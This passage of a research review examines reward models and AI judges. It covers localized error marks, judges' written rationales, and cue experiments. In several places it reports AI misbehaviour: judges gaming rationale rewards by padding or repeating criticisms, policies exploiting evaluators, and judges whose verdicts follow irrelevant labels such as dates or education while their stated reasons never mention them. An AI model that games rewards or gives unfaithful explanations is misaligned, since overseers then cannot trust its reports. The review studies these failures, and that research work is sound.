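The same evaluator supplied the training signal and measured the main results, so a policy that had learned to exploit it would also have appeared to improve. Two other results suggest the improvement was real. The larger policy's accuracy score on questions with known answers rose from 70.6 to 80.2, and a different judge preferred the new method's responses to those of rival methods in 11 of 12 comparisons.

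### What a location adds for another model

Sometimes another model reads the pointer. Min and colleagues took GPT-4o-mini's wrong solutions to MATH problems and gave the model up to three attempts to correct each one, varying the information it received about the error.

| What GPT-4o-mini received | Corrected on first attempt | Corrected within three attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Only the fact that the answer was wrong | 8.5% | 16.9% |
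| Marks on suspect paragraphs | 8.9% | 19.1% |
| Marks on suspect tokens | 11.4% | 19.9% |
| Marks from the reference labels | 14.4% | 20.3% |

Over three attempts, most of the benefit came from having any location at all. Marking tokens instead of paragraphs added only 0.8 percentage points. The percentages in the table are all consistent with a sample of 236 solutions, and if that was the sample size, the difference is two solutions. Token marks made a larger difference on the first attempt.

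In the last row, GPT-4o-mini failed to correct about four in five of its solutions even with the best marks available. Its main difficulty with these problems was probably knowing what to write instead.

Maniparambil, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search*, studied a related training method, self-distillation. The method gives a model its own wrong solution along with a correct one, and measures how much adding the correct one changes the model's predictions at each token. The hope is that the biggest changes will occur at the errors, which would provide a training signal for every token without anyone having to mark the errors.

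The researchers compared each model's reaction just after the first error with its reactions elsewhere in the same solution. On their scale, 0 means the reaction to the error was no stronger than usual, and 1 means it was roughly one standard deviation stronger. Across three sets of logic and mathematics problems, a model with 1.7 billion parameters scored between −0.17 and 0.14. Although it had the correct solution and produced a number for every token, those numbers were almost no help in locating the error.

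The researchers then replaced the correct solution with a critique by GPT-5.2, which had seen that solution, and the scores rose to between 0.75 and 0.99. Part of this improvement comes from using a much stronger model as the critic, since the small model's critiques of its own work produced scores of only 0.16 to 0.25. But a model with 32 billion parameters also did better with its own critiques (0.40 to 0.54) than with the correct solution (0.09 to 0.21). Maniparambil and colleagues argue that to find an error, a model has to compare the two solutions until it reaches the place where they conflict, and that writing a critique requires this search but scoring tokens does not.

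Each critique quoted the wrong sentences exactly and gave a reason for each. The researchers also tried GPT-5.2's critiques with only the quotations or only the reasons. The model's reaction was less localized to the error without the quotations, and it moved away from the wrong text less without the reasons. This might help explain why exact marks did so little for GPT-4o-mini, since those marks came without reasons.

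### Marking regions of an image

*ImageDoctor* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a reward model that marks flaws in generated images. Its training data come from RichHF-18K, a set of about 18,000 images that 27 annotators scored for plausibility, match with the prompt, aesthetics and overall quality. The annotators also marked where the flaws were, and each image has two heatmaps that give every pixel an intensity. One shows artifacts such as distorted hands, and the other shows where the image departs from the prompt.

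ImageDoctor first lists boxes around regions that may contain flaws, then writes its reasons, gives the four scores and draws both heatmaps. It learned this format from examples in which the boxes came from the human heatmaps and the reasons came from Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini received the human scores and the marked regions, with instructions to explain the scores as if it had given them. The reasons in the examples are therefore guesses about the annotators' thinking.

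The researchers then used reinforcement learning to improve the model's judgments. Part of the reward, the grounding reward, depends on the boxes. A simple reward for covering flaws would be easy to hack, because one box around the whole image covers everything. The grounding reward combines three measures to prevent this:

- Completeness is how much of the highlighted area the boxes cover.
- Compactness is the average heatmap intensity inside the boxes, which falls when a box includes normal parts of the image.
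- Uniqueness is a penalty for boxes that overlap heavily.

If the annotators marked nothing, the model scores 1 for drawing no boxes and 0 for drawing any. It also scores 0 for drawing no boxes when they did mark something. The rule for blank heatmaps is especially useful, because a model that must always point at something will mark good regions.

ImageDoctor's scores had an average correlation of 0.741 with the human scores. The earlier model trained on the same data had a reported correlation of 0.586, though its released version reached 0.638 when Guo and colleagues tested it. The heatmaps improved much less. Their correlation with the human heatmaps rose from 0.556 to 0.571 for artifacts and from 0.212 to 0.225 for departures from the prompt. Guo and colleagues attribute the latter result partly to annotators disagreeing about where such a flaw is.

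These imperfect heatmaps were still useful for training. The researchers trained an image generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5, either on ImageDoctor's scores alone or on the scores plus a reward for each pixel based on the heatmaps. Before this training, the generator scored 0.818 on ImageReward, an automatic measure of how much people would like an image. Training on the scores alone raised this to 1.029, and adding the heatmaps raised it to 1.100. The heatmaps also improved results on two other automatic measures. But all three measures are also models, and they may make some of the same errors as ImageDoctor.

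### Judgments without a location

It may be hard to mark where an image departs from its prompt, partly because the flaw can be something missing. If the prompt asks for a dog and the image doesn't contain one, no region is wrong. One solution is to mark the prompt instead, as in the human data behind ImageDoctor, which include a list of the prompt's words that the image didn't match.

*Rubrics to Tokens* (2026) addresses the same problem in text. It trains a model to mark the tokens relevant to a given criterion. The labels depend on whether the criterion applies to the whole response (global) or concerns a specific element (local).

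| Criterion | Tokens marked if the response meets it | Tokens marked if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Global, such as a tone, word limit or format | All | All |
| Local, requiring something, such as the opening "My Answer:" | The required text | None |
| Local, forbidding something, such as the word "ride" | None | The forbidden text |

A failure has a specific location only when the response contains something it shouldn't. A single insult is easy to mark, but tone can be as hard to locate as length, since condescension may come from many phrases that would each be harmless alone. Inconsistency is even harder to locate. If a report dates a company's founding to 1998 in the introduction and 2001 in the conclusion, a useful pointer has to mark both dates and explain that they conflict.

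The division is too crude in places. In one example, a response had to be entirely in capital letters but switched to lower case partway through a sentence. The model marked every token, but a person would have marked only the lowercase words. In another, the response had to state that human emissions are the main cause of recent global warming, but it blamed the sun. According to the table, a missing statement should produce no marks, but the trained model marked the false claim about the sun, which is more helpful.

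During training, a rule or a separate judge decides whether the response meets each criterion, giving a verdict $s$ of 1 or −1. The token model gives each token a relevance $p_t$ between 0 and 1, and the token's reward is $s\,p_t$. The method then subtracts the average token reward in that response and divides by the standard deviation. A second reward, based on how well the whole response meets the criteria, covers failures that can't be tied to particular tokens.

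*Rubrics to Tokens* describes the subtraction as neutralizing criteria for which all tokens are equally relevant. This is true if the relevance scores are exactly equal, but a trained model's scores rarely are. Suppose half the tokens have a relevance of 0.98 and half have 0.99. The standard deviation is 0.005, so dividing by it turns this trivial difference into rewards of −1 and 1. Unless the software guards against this, a criterion that doesn't apply to any particular part of the response could produce large but meaningless token rewards.

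The marks helped slightly overall. On IFEval, a test of instruction following, a policy trained with them followed every instruction in 85.2% of prompts, compared with 83.0% when every token had the same weight and 70.4% when the weights were random. On IFBench, a harder test, the policy scored 34.7% with the learned marks and 33.0% with either equal or random weights.

### Whether the pointer enters the score

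The marks in Li and colleagues' training method help determine the reward, as the region ratings in *SRUM* do. The marks are therefore faithful to the reward by construction, but they don't show why the evaluator thought a figure was wrong.

In *Rubrics to Tokens*, the token marks affect how the reward is spread over the response, but a separate rule or judge gives the verdict without using them. If that judge rejects a response for a bad reason, the token model will still mark the tokens that seem most relevant to the criterion, and a reviewer could easily mistake those marks for the judge's reason.

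ImageDoctor draws its boxes before it gives its scores, so the boxes could influence them. But when Guo and colleagues tested a version that skipped the boxes and reasons, its scores had an average correlation of 0.729 with human scores, barely below the full model's 0.741. The boxes may still change individual scores, but the grounding reward only measures whether the boxes match human marks, so a reviewer shouldn't assume that a boxed region caused a low score.

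Even when a model scores every token, the highlighted tokens may not affect the final decision. Min and colleagues used their token scores to choose the best of ten solutions to each problem. The most successful rule compared only the lowest token error probability in each solution and picked the solution where it was smallest. This rule chose a correct solution 35.2% of the time. The tokens with the highest error probabilities, which a reviewer would see highlighted most brightly, played no part in the choice. A rule based on the 10% of tokens with the highest error probabilities did almost as well, at 34.3%, and would have been much easier to explain.

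Some reward models learn from localized labels without producing a pointer at all. Ryu, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone*, trained one called SURE to score corrections of ungrammatical sentences. Three language models compared pairs of corrections and also judged whether each correction had fixed each marked error in the original sentence. The training loss is

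$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pair}} + 0.5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{critic}} + 0.2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{span}}.$$

The first term trains the overall score to favor the better correction. The second trains separate scores for grammar, fluency and preservation of meaning in the same way. The third trains the model to predict which of the marked errors a correction fixes.

After training, Ryu and colleagues remove the error marks from the input and discard the part of the model that predicts spans. SURE agreed with human preferences in 65.4% of comparisons on one benchmark, against 60.2% for an evaluator based on GPT-4.1-mini, but a reviewer gets only four numbers. Keeping the span predictions would give the reviewer something to inspect, but it wouldn't explain the score, because SURE doesn't calculate the score from them.

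## Written rationales and how training shapes them

A generative judge can locate a flaw by describing it in words instead of marking it. A reviewer who reads that the first ad runs past the 100-character limit knows where to look and what to check, but learns almost nothing from reading that the other ad is "more engaging". Judges can give either kind of reason, and which one they give depends heavily on what their training rewards.

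### Why rewarding the verdict leaves the reasons free

A generative judge writes its judgment one token at a time, usually giving its reasons before its verdict. In a common form of verdict-only training, the judge writes several judgments, say eight, of the same pair of responses. A program compares each verdict with the human choice and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Training then raises the probability of every token in the judgments that scored above the group's average and lowers the probability of every token in the rest.

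Suppose six of the eight verdicts are right. The average reward is 0.75, so all six get the same boost, whether the reason given is a real error, good formatting or an error that isn't there. If all eight verdicts are right, none is above average, so the judge learns nothing from the difference between its good reasons and bad ones.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* argues that training on verdicts alone does more harm in judging than in mathematics, because a comparison has only two possible verdicts and a guess is right half the time. The researchers measured how often judges are right for bad reasons using HelpSteer3, a public dataset in which people compared two responses and explained their preference. The judge's critique failed to match the human one in 26.1% of right verdicts for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44.2% for a 7-billion-parameter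 judge built for the task. Right answers reached by bad reasoning were rare on the MATH-500 problems, though they are common on harder ones such as those in Omni-MATH.

### Comparing a judge's reasons with human reasons

The most detailed study of how a reward model's reasons change during training is *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team. It introduces a measure of how well the model's reasons agree with human reasons, and RationaleRM, a training method that uses this measure.

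The researchers began with 1,000 HelpSteer3 comparisons, a quarter each from general conversation, code, science and multilingual tasks. GPT-5 split the human comments on each comparison into "atomic" points, each a single specific criticism, and dropped vague remarks and duplicates. They kept comparisons with three to seven points, and the average was 4.4.

The judge then lists five reasons in order of importance and gives its verdict. Another language model scores each pairing of a human point $i$ with a judge's reason $j$, where the score $s_{ij}$ is between 0 and 1. It is instructed to be strict about location, so a reason that calls something illogical without specifying where scores 0.

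Each reason can count toward only one human point. Otherwise a broad complaint such as "Response A ignores the instructions" could earn credit for every instruction that Response A broke. The total for a comparison is the best one-to-one matching $\pi$,

$$S = \max_{\pi} \sum_{(i,j)\in\pi} s_{ij},$$

and rationale consistency is the average share of human points that the judge recovers over $N$ comparisons, where comparison $k$ has $|R_h^{(k)}|$ human points:

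$$\mathrm{RC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \frac{S^{(k)}}{|R_h^{(k)}|}.$$

In one comparison, a user wanted ads of at most 100 characters for something called Tips, built around the idea of playing a game in advance to relieve stress. People preferred Response B, though they noted that it left out the idea of playing in advance. They noted that Response A left out the name, used hashtags and exceeded the limit.

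The OpenAI models o3 and o3-mini both chose Response B. o3's reasons covered three of the four points (the missing name, the broken limit and the missing idea), for a consistency of 75%. o3-mini's reasons covered none of them. It cited the emoji in Response B as a strength and counted the response as meeting the limit because the heading read "Under 100 Characters". A policy trained against a judge like this could learn to claim that it has followed an instruction instead of following it. This weakness is visible in the rationale but not in the verdict, assuming o3-mini really relied on the heading.

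The same pattern appeared across 19 models. For example, o3-mini was about as accurate as o3, but its consistency was almost 50% lower. Even the best models recovered only about 40% of the points humans had listed. Changing the model used to match the lists made little difference, and the models ranked similarly on a separate set of 207 creative-writing comparisons that other annotators had labeled.

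Wang and colleagues call a right verdict with wrong reasons "deceptive alignment". That term usually refers to a model that behaves well in training so that it can pursue some other goal later, and nothing in these experiments suggests that o3-mini was doing so.

A low score also doesn't prove that a judge's reasons are bad. A judge that gives five reasons can't cover all seven points on a human list, and the instructions for splitting the comments keep only criticisms, so accurate praise doesn't raise the score. Human lists are incomplete too. In one case, the judge correctly pointed to the exact error, the name "Valencia" misspelled as "Valcia", but its consistency was zero because the human list didn't mention the typo.

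### How located reasons decay

Wang and colleagues next trained two versions of the same judge, changing only the reward. One version's reward depended only on whether its verdict was right, while the other's also depended on how well its reasons matched the human points.

| | Before training | Trained on verdicts | Trained on verdicts and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency on HelpSteer3 | 25.1% | 21.1% | 37.2% |
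| Consistency on creative writing | 23.9% | 16.8% | 25.3% |
| Reasons that only praise one response | 17.8% | 62.0% | 0.05% |

The two versions earned almost identical rewards for their verdicts during training, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have seen no difference. But verdict-only training made the judge's reasons worse. Before training, most of them cited specific evidence, such as the exact place of an error. Training shifted them toward professional-sounding claims with no specific location, such as "the code has a logical error", and generic comparisons, such as "Response B is more detailed". Wang and colleagues explain that checking evidence takes effort and barely affects the reward, so the judge stops checking and relies on signs of quality that are easier to spot.

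The rise in one-sided praise fits this explanation, since a judge can praise one response without examining the other. The fall to 0.05% is harder to interpret because the human points were all criticisms, so a judge rewarded for matching them would stop writing praise anyway.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* found a similar difference in vocabulary. A judge trained on verdicts used 1,633 different adjectives and verbs in its critiques of the HelpSteer3 validation set, and often used words such as "comprehensive" and "clear". A judge trained on both verdicts and human critiques used 4,436, and more often used words such as "incorrect" and "unusable".

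This decay is a serious problem for a developer who hopes to find reward hacking by reading rationales, because the usual way of making a judge more accurate can also remove the details a reviewer would check.

### Rewarding reasons and verdicts together

RationaleRM multiplies two rewards:

$$R = R_{\text{rationale}} \times R_{\text{outcome}}, \qquad R_{\text{rationale}} = \frac{1}{|R_h|}\sum_{k} P@k \cdot \mathbb{I}(k).$$

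$R_{\text{outcome}}$ is 1 for the right verdict and 0 for the wrong one, so a wrong verdict reduces the whole reward to zero. $\mathbb{I}(k)$ is 1 if the judge's $k$-th reason matches a human point, and $P@k$ is the share of its first $k$ reasons that match. The rationale reward is higher when the judge lists the important reasons first. If there are four human points and the judge's first, third and fourth reasons match, the rationale reward is $(1 + 2/3 + 3/4)/4$, or about 0.60. If the third, fourth and fifth reasons match instead, it is about 0.36.

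Under this formula, adding a reason to the end of the list can raise the reward but never lower it. Wang and colleagues limited the number of reasons during evaluation but not during training. They don't report any padding of the lists, but another team had this kind of problem with a similar reward.

The combined reward also improved the verdicts. RM-Bench tests whether a judge notices subtle errors despite differences in style, and JudgeBench uses difficult questions about knowledge and reasoning. The larger of two judges scored 84.9% on RM-Bench with verdict-only training and 87.1% with the combined reward. Its JudgeBench score rose from 75.7% to 82.0%. The smaller judge improved from 83.6% to 86.7% on RM-Bench and from 70.0% to 79.1% on JudgeBench.

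The researchers then trained a policy against each version of the larger judge and tested both policies on Arena Hard v2, a benchmark of demanding requests. On creative writing, the policy trained against the verdict-only judge scored 62.0%, and the one trained against the other judge scored 69.1%. On the remaining prompts, the scores were 19.1% and 21.2%, with overlapping margins of error, so that gain is less certain.

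Wang and colleagues also tried rewarding only the reasons. The judge learned to write reasons that matched the human points, but then gave verdicts that contradicted its own reasons. Evidently, good reasons don't guarantee a matching verdict, even when the judge writes the verdict last.

### Right verdicts with the wrong reasons

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a judge's bad reasons predict problems when a policy trains against that judge. In the paper's example, a user froze during a presentation. One response is sympathetic and uses bullet points, while the other lectures the user about the amygdala. The judge picks the sympathetic response, but its reason is that a bulleted list is easier to scan. A policy trained against this judge may learn to write lists rather than to be sympathetic.

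They measure the problem as the share of right verdicts that come with the wrong reasons:

$$\text{S-Corr} = \frac{\text{right verdicts whose rationale misses the decisive reason}}{\text{all right verdicts}}.$$

"S-Corr" stands for spurious correctness. A grader, Gemini 3 Pro, reads a reference rationale, identifies the factors that decided the comparison, and checks whether the judge named them. If the reference cites a calculation error and the judge's rationale cites tone instead, the judge fails.

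Lai and colleagues first compared two public judges, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, whose accuracy differed by at most 0.6 percentage points on each of three benchmarks. But on HelpSteer3, 59.0% of RRM-32B's right verdicts had the wrong reasons, compared with 40.0% of Qwen3-14B's, and the other two benchmarks showed similar gaps. When they trained the same policy against each judge, the reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained against Qwen3-14B kept improving on real tasks, while the one trained against RRM-32B collapsed. The judges come from different developers and differ in many ways, so their reasons may not explain why one policy collapsed and the other didn't.

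The main experiment was better controlled. The researchers trained Qwen3 judges with 8 and 14 billion parameters either on verdicts alone or with R-Align, which gives a reward of 1 only when the verdict is right and the reasons match the reference. They then trained a policy against each judge. The table shows results on HelpSteer3 and each policy's average score over eight benchmarks, which was 53.9 before training.

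| Judge | Right verdicts | Of these, wrong reasons | Verdict and reasons both right | Policy's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, no further training | 72.9% | 45.8% | 39.5% | 58.1 |
| 8B, verdicts only | 72.9% | 44.6% | 40.4% | 57.6 |
| 8B, R-Align | 73.1% | 34.6% | 47.8% | 59.7 |
| 14B, no further training | 74.1% | 40.0% | 44.5% | 59.1 |
| 14B, verdicts only | 75.5% | 46.9% | 40.1% | 59.4 |
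| 14B, R-Align | 76.3% | 29.2% | 54.0% | 61.7 |

Training only on verdicts made the larger judge more accurate but its reasons worse, as in the RationaleRM experiment. It barely changed the smaller judge's reasons, so such training doesn't always make reasons worse. R-Align improved both judges' reasons and produced the best policy at each size.

The policies did not receive the judges' reasons. A response earned a reward of 1 if the judge preferred it to a reference response and −1 otherwise, with a penalty for excessive length. Better reasons could therefore have helped only if they came with better verdicts on the policies' own outputs. Benchmarks of other models' outputs may not measure the quality of those verdicts well.

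Lai and colleagues report that a judge's accuracy on HelpSteer3 had a correlation of only 0.366 with the policy's later performance, while the share of comparisons where both verdict and reasons were right had a correlation of 0.947. This contrast depends heavily on RRM-32B. Among the six judges in the table, the correlations are about 0.81 for accuracy and 0.90 for the stricter measure. Reasons still look like the better predictor, but by a small margin and on very few judges. The 14-billion-parameter judge trained on verdicts is an exception, since it gave worse reasons than the untrained one but produced a slightly better policy.

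Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference rationales for HelpSteer3 by combining several people's comments. For the other two benchmarks, it was shown only which response had won and had to explain why, and it was instructed to cite minor factors if it found no important difference. Some of these references may therefore justify a choice that a person made for another reason, or for no good reason. Human annotators largely agreed with Gemini's grading on 53 HelpSteer3 cases (an F1 of 0.90), but they checked only whether two rationales matched, not whether the reference was correct.

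### Learning from a limited supply of human critiques

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* found that two strong models judged critiques more accurately when they had a human critique for comparison. The test used 49 critiques that the researchers had checked by hand. When asked directly whether each critique was correct, Gemini 2.5 Pro classified 73.5% of them correctly and GPT-5 mini 49.0%. When the models instead compared the main arguments in each critique with those in a human critique of the same responses, their accuracy rose to 91.8% and 85.7%.

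Newer models seem to have the same difficulty with a related task. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026), three models, including GPT-6 Luna, rated the correctness of explanations that language models had given for denying requests. The three raters gave 84% to 89% of the explanations a 4 or 5 out of 5, and their ratings had little relation to how faithful the explanations were.

The critique-matching method relies on human critiques. A wrong verdict gets a reward of 0, while a correct verdict gets 1, plus a bonus if the judge's main arguments sufficiently match the human ones. This is more lenient than R-Align, which gives no reward for a correct verdict with bad reasons.

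Only 36,255 of the 164,062 training comparisons had human critiques. In a smaller trial, the researchers gave the bonus on one half of HelpSteer3 and rewarded only verdicts on the other. This did worse than ignoring the critiques, perhaps because the two halves had conflicting rewards. The researchers instead trained another reward model, the MetaRM, to predict the reward where there was no human critique. They kept updating it as the judge changed, because a fixed version became steadily less accurate.

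The resulting 7-billion-parameter judge was more accurate than its verdict-only counterpart on all seven test sets, by an average of about 1.9 percentage points. The published averages differ by 3.2 points, but one of them doesn't match the individual results it summarizes. The researchers also trained a policy against each judge and had four other models compare the outputs. They chose the policy trained against the critique-matching judge in 52.3% of comparisons and the other policy in 39.4%. The first policy also wrote shorter responses, so a bias toward longer responses doesn't explain the result.

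A judge in training is a policy, and it can hack the reward it gets for its reasons. When the researchers rewarded the share of human arguments that a critique covered, the judge learned to write too many criticisms, because each one was another chance of a match. They switched to an F1 measure, which also penalizes criticisms that match nothing. Late in training, the judge began repeating identical criticisms, and its reward for reasons rose while its verdicts got worse. The researchers then told the grading model to give zero to any critique that repeats itself. Each fix closed one loophole, so a developer who requires located reasons should expect the judge to find easy ways of appearing to supply them.

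### Grading reasons without a reference

Human critiques are expensive, and a good reason may differ from the one a person wrote. *Judging the Justification* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2026) proposes DeCert, a method that instead checks whether the rationale holds up as an argument. DeCert breaks the rationale into claims, records which claims depend on which others, and computes three scores from 0 to 1.

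**Soundness** measures whether a rationale's claims are true and follow from one another. A model checks each claim against its evidence and each inference against its premises. A conclusion can't score higher than the lowest-scoring claim it depends on. For example, if the conclusion that Response B is wrong depends on the claim that it misquotes a statute, and that claim scores 0.2, the conclusion scores at most 0.2, even if the inference is logical.

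**Coverage** measures whether the rationale addresses the important issues. Another model reads the two responses without seeing the rationale and lists up to six such issues, each with a weight. The score is the weighted share of these issues that the rationale addresses with valid claims.

**Decision support** measures whether the verified claims are enough to justify the verdict. The method compares the responses on several criteria, each with a weight $\omega_k$. On each criterion, the comparison has a value between −1 (B is much better) and 1 (A is much better). The verified claims may not determine this value exactly, so they give an interval $[L_k, U_k]$. The minimum support for a verdict $v$, which is 1 for A and −1 for B, is

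$$B(v) = \sum_k \omega_k\,(v\,m_k - h_k),$$

where $m_k$ is the middle of the interval and $h_k$ is half its width, so wider intervals reduce the support. For a verdict of A, the result is the weighted sum of the lower ends, which is the worst case for A.

Suppose a judge prefers A, and the criteria are correctness, following instructions and clarity:

| Criterion | Weight | What the rationale establishes | Interval | Worst case for A |
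|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.5 | A is clearly better | [0.4, 1] | 0.20 |
| Instructions | 0.3 | The responses are close | [−0.2, 0.2] | −0.06 |
| Clarity | 0.2 | Nothing | [−1, 1] | −0.20 |

The minimum support for A is $0.20 - 0.06 - 0.20 = -0.06$. The evidence so far favors A, but B could still be better overall if it is much clearer, so the rationale doesn't establish that A is better. If the judge then shows that the responses are equally clear, the third interval shrinks to zero and the minimum support rises to 0.14, which means A is better under every possibility the rationale leaves open. The judge has to show the tie because the method doesn't assume that the responses are equal on a criterion the rationale doesn't mention.

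The method converts minimum support to a score with $(1+B)/2$, so these two cases get 0.47 and 0.57. It then takes the geometric mean of the three scores, which is zero if any of them is zero.

For example, two rationales compared responses to a question asking how many hours light takes to travel $7.15 \times 10^{12}$ meters. Response A correctly answered 6.62 hours, while Response B made a conversion error and answered about five minutes. Both rationales favored A. One identified the conversion error and scored 0.981 overall. The other called the five-minute answer "factually correct" and favored A mainly for its presentation. It scored 0.488 overall, with full marks for decision support because its conclusions favored A, but only 0.232 for soundness and 0.5 for coverage.

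Sun and colleagues use such pairs to handle groups in which every verdict is right. They sample eight judgments of each comparison. If some verdicts are wrong, training favors the best judgment over the worst, and a right verdict always ranks above a wrong one. If all are right, training favors the judgment with the best rationale over the one with the worst, provided the gap is large enough.

| Judge | Training | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
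|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Verdicts only | 63.3% | 39.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | DeCert | 67.0% | 42.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | Verdicts only | 73.5% | 48.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | DeCert | 76.2% | 52.0% |

A verdict counts in the JudgeBench results only if the judge gives it in both orders of the responses, so these results aren't comparable with RationaleRM's. DeCert also increased agreement with human reasons, from 0.206 to 0.262 on a measure like RationaleRM's reward, although its training used no human reasons.

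The scores are imperfect. When Sun and colleagues planted flaws in rationales, the overall score fell noticeably for 89.5% of those with fabricated evidence and 92.0% of those with a reversed verdict, but only 67.4% of those with key issues removed. The score also fell for about a fifth of rationales when only true but irrelevant details were added. Mittal and Arike tested judges of mathematical solutions, and these also had difficulty with omissions.

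The list of important issues is probably the weakest part. On a test set, GPT-4o-mini, which supplied the list, found only 29% of the issues that human annotators had identified, and only 32% of the issues it listed matched the annotators'. A rationale can therefore get full marks for coverage while missing most of what people would consider important.

### Good reasons and the cause of a verdict

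A judge that always prefers the longer response would choose correctly in the question about light, where the longer response happens to be correct. It would then search the other response for a fault and quote the conversion error exactly. This rationale would pass under RationaleRM and R-Align because people would have listed the same error, and under DeCert because the evidence is real and supports the verdict. But the error would not have affected the choice. If the wrong response had been longer, the judge would have picked it and found something else to criticize.

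All four methods test whether the reasons match human reasons or make a valid argument, but neither test shows that the reasons caused the verdict. Rewarding correct verdicts as well lowers the reward for a judge that decides by length alone, because length often picks the wrong response. But a judge could still be partly biased toward length and give reasons that never mention it.

The improved accuracy is some evidence that the written reasons affect the verdict, since a judge that has just written down a real error can use it when reaching its verdict. But training on reasons could also make the judge better at reading responses in general, which would improve its reasons and its verdicts separately.

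A further test by Sun and colleagues has the same ambiguity. They edited one response in each of about 1,000 pairs to change an important issue. After DeCert training, the Llama judge's rationale reflected the change in 88.9% of cases, up from 64.5%. This shows that the judge doesn't write the same rationale regardless of the response, and it makes the rationales more useful to a reviewer who wants to check a response. But the edit could affect the rationale and the verdict independently, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their analyses don't establish that the rationales reflect how the judge decides. Testing that requires changing one possible cause at a time, such as a cue or the rationale itself, and seeing whether the verdict changes.

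## Testing whether a judge's stated reasons moved its verdict

A judge's rationale may be sound and still have had nothing to do with its verdict. Researchers test for this by changing something that should make no difference, such as a label naming the author, and checking whether the verdict changes. If the verdict changes but the rationale discusses only the quality of the text, the rationale omits part of the cause.

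### How a cue experiment works

In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) had judges compare the same two responses twice. In one version of the prompt, they added sentences that dated the first response to 2025 and the second to 1950. In the other, they swapped the dates. Researchers call such a label a cue. The question, the responses and their order stayed the same. Each time, the judge named the better response and gave a short reason.

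GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash each judged 100 pairs of answers from ELI5, a collection of plain-language explanations from Reddit, and 100 pairs of short stories from LitBench, a creative-writing benchmark. On ELI5, GPT-4o picked the first answer 72% of the time when it was labeled 2025 and 42% when it was labeled 1950. The difference, 30 percentage points, is the verdict shift. At least 30 of the 100 verdicts changed, and more may have, because changes toward the older date cancel out changes toward the newer one in this net figure.

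The same labels shifted Gemini's verdicts by 16 points on ELI5 but only 4 on LitBench, which is too little to mean much with 100 pairs. Labels about authorship also shifted verdicts. On ELI5, GPT-4o's moved 18 points toward answers attributed to an expert over those of unknown origin, and on LitBench, Gemini's moved 22 points toward stories attributed to a human over those attributed to a language model.

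None of the rationales mentioned a label, and they instead cited qualities such as clarity, fluency and completeness. A date can be relevant, since an explanation of genetics from 1950 is probably outdated, but a judge that marks an answer down for its age should say so.

### Labels that judges follow and labels they mention

*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) extended the experiment to six judges and six kinds of label: the source of the text, its date, and its author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. It again used 100 pairs each from ELI5 and LitBench. The table shows the LitBench results for date and education.

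| Judge | Shift toward "2025" (points) | Rationales mentioning the date | Shift toward "educated" (points) | Rationales mentioning education |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 0% | 8 | 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 | 1% | 19 | 3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 | 0% | 35 | 6.5% |
| Qwen3 235B | 29 | 5% | 74 | 13% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 | 0% | 65 | 1.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 | 0% | 46 | 5.5% |

Claude 3 Haiku's preference between two stories depended mostly on which one was labeled with the recent date, but its rationales never mentioned dates. Averaged over all judges and labels, verdicts shifted by about 18 points on ELI5 and 23 on LitBench. Rationales mentioned the label about 10% of the time on ELI5 and no more than 2% on LitBench. Judges may rely more on labels for stories because stories have no correct answer to check.

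There were exceptions. Gender labels shifted verdicts by at most 6 points, in no consistent direction, and ethnicity labels by at most 8. On ELI5, Qwen3 mentioned the author's education in 76% of its rationales and Gemma in 58%. Both models also often mentioned the date, but their verdicts still shifted by 32 and 37 points. Mentioning an influence does not remove it, but a reviewer who reads the rationale can at least discount the verdict.

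Ethnicity labels produced the opposite mismatch. They appeared in 46% of Qwen3's ELI5 rationales, but its verdicts shifted by only 3 points. So a rationale's mention or omission of a label doesn't prove whether the label affected the verdict.

### Counting omissions only where the verdict changed

The acknowledgment rates in these two studies cover every rationale, including those for pairs where the label made no difference. A rationale need not mention a label that didn't affect the choice, so a low rate is a problem only alongside a large shift in verdicts. A better measure counts only the cases where the label changed the decision.

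In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on decisions about hiring, loans and university admissions. They created two versions of each application that differed in one attribute, then compared the number of decisions that changed in each direction to see whether chance could explain the difference. If it couldn't, they checked how often the model had cited the attribute as a reason when its decision changed. They counted an influence as unstated if the model cited it in no more than 30% of those responses.

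In one example, Claude Sonnet 4 read two versions of a loan application that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. It rejected one, explaining that the applicant's debt-to-income ratio was a decisive problem, and approved the other, explaining that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed that ratio. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed.

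This effect is much smaller than those in the studies of judges, but the example shows how a localized judgment could mislead a reviewer. A pointer to the debt ratio would mark a real and relevant number in both applications, so a reviewer who saw only one of them would have no reason to doubt the decision.

Longer reasoning may not reveal the cause either. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) asked three judges whether responses were safe, sometimes adding a sentence about the consequences of the scores. Without that sentence, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 flagged 33.1% of a set of borderline-harmful responses as unsafe. When told that high-scoring models would be deployed to millions of users, it flagged 23.3%. This was the largest shift they highlighted, and the shifts were smaller and less consistent on a second safety benchmark.

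The researchers searched R1's reasoning for keywords and reported no mention of these consequences in 4,560 judgments. A count of zero is surprising because the keywords include ordinary words such as "consequence" and "production", which would probably appear at least once in thousands of discussions of harmful content. The search may not have worked as intended.

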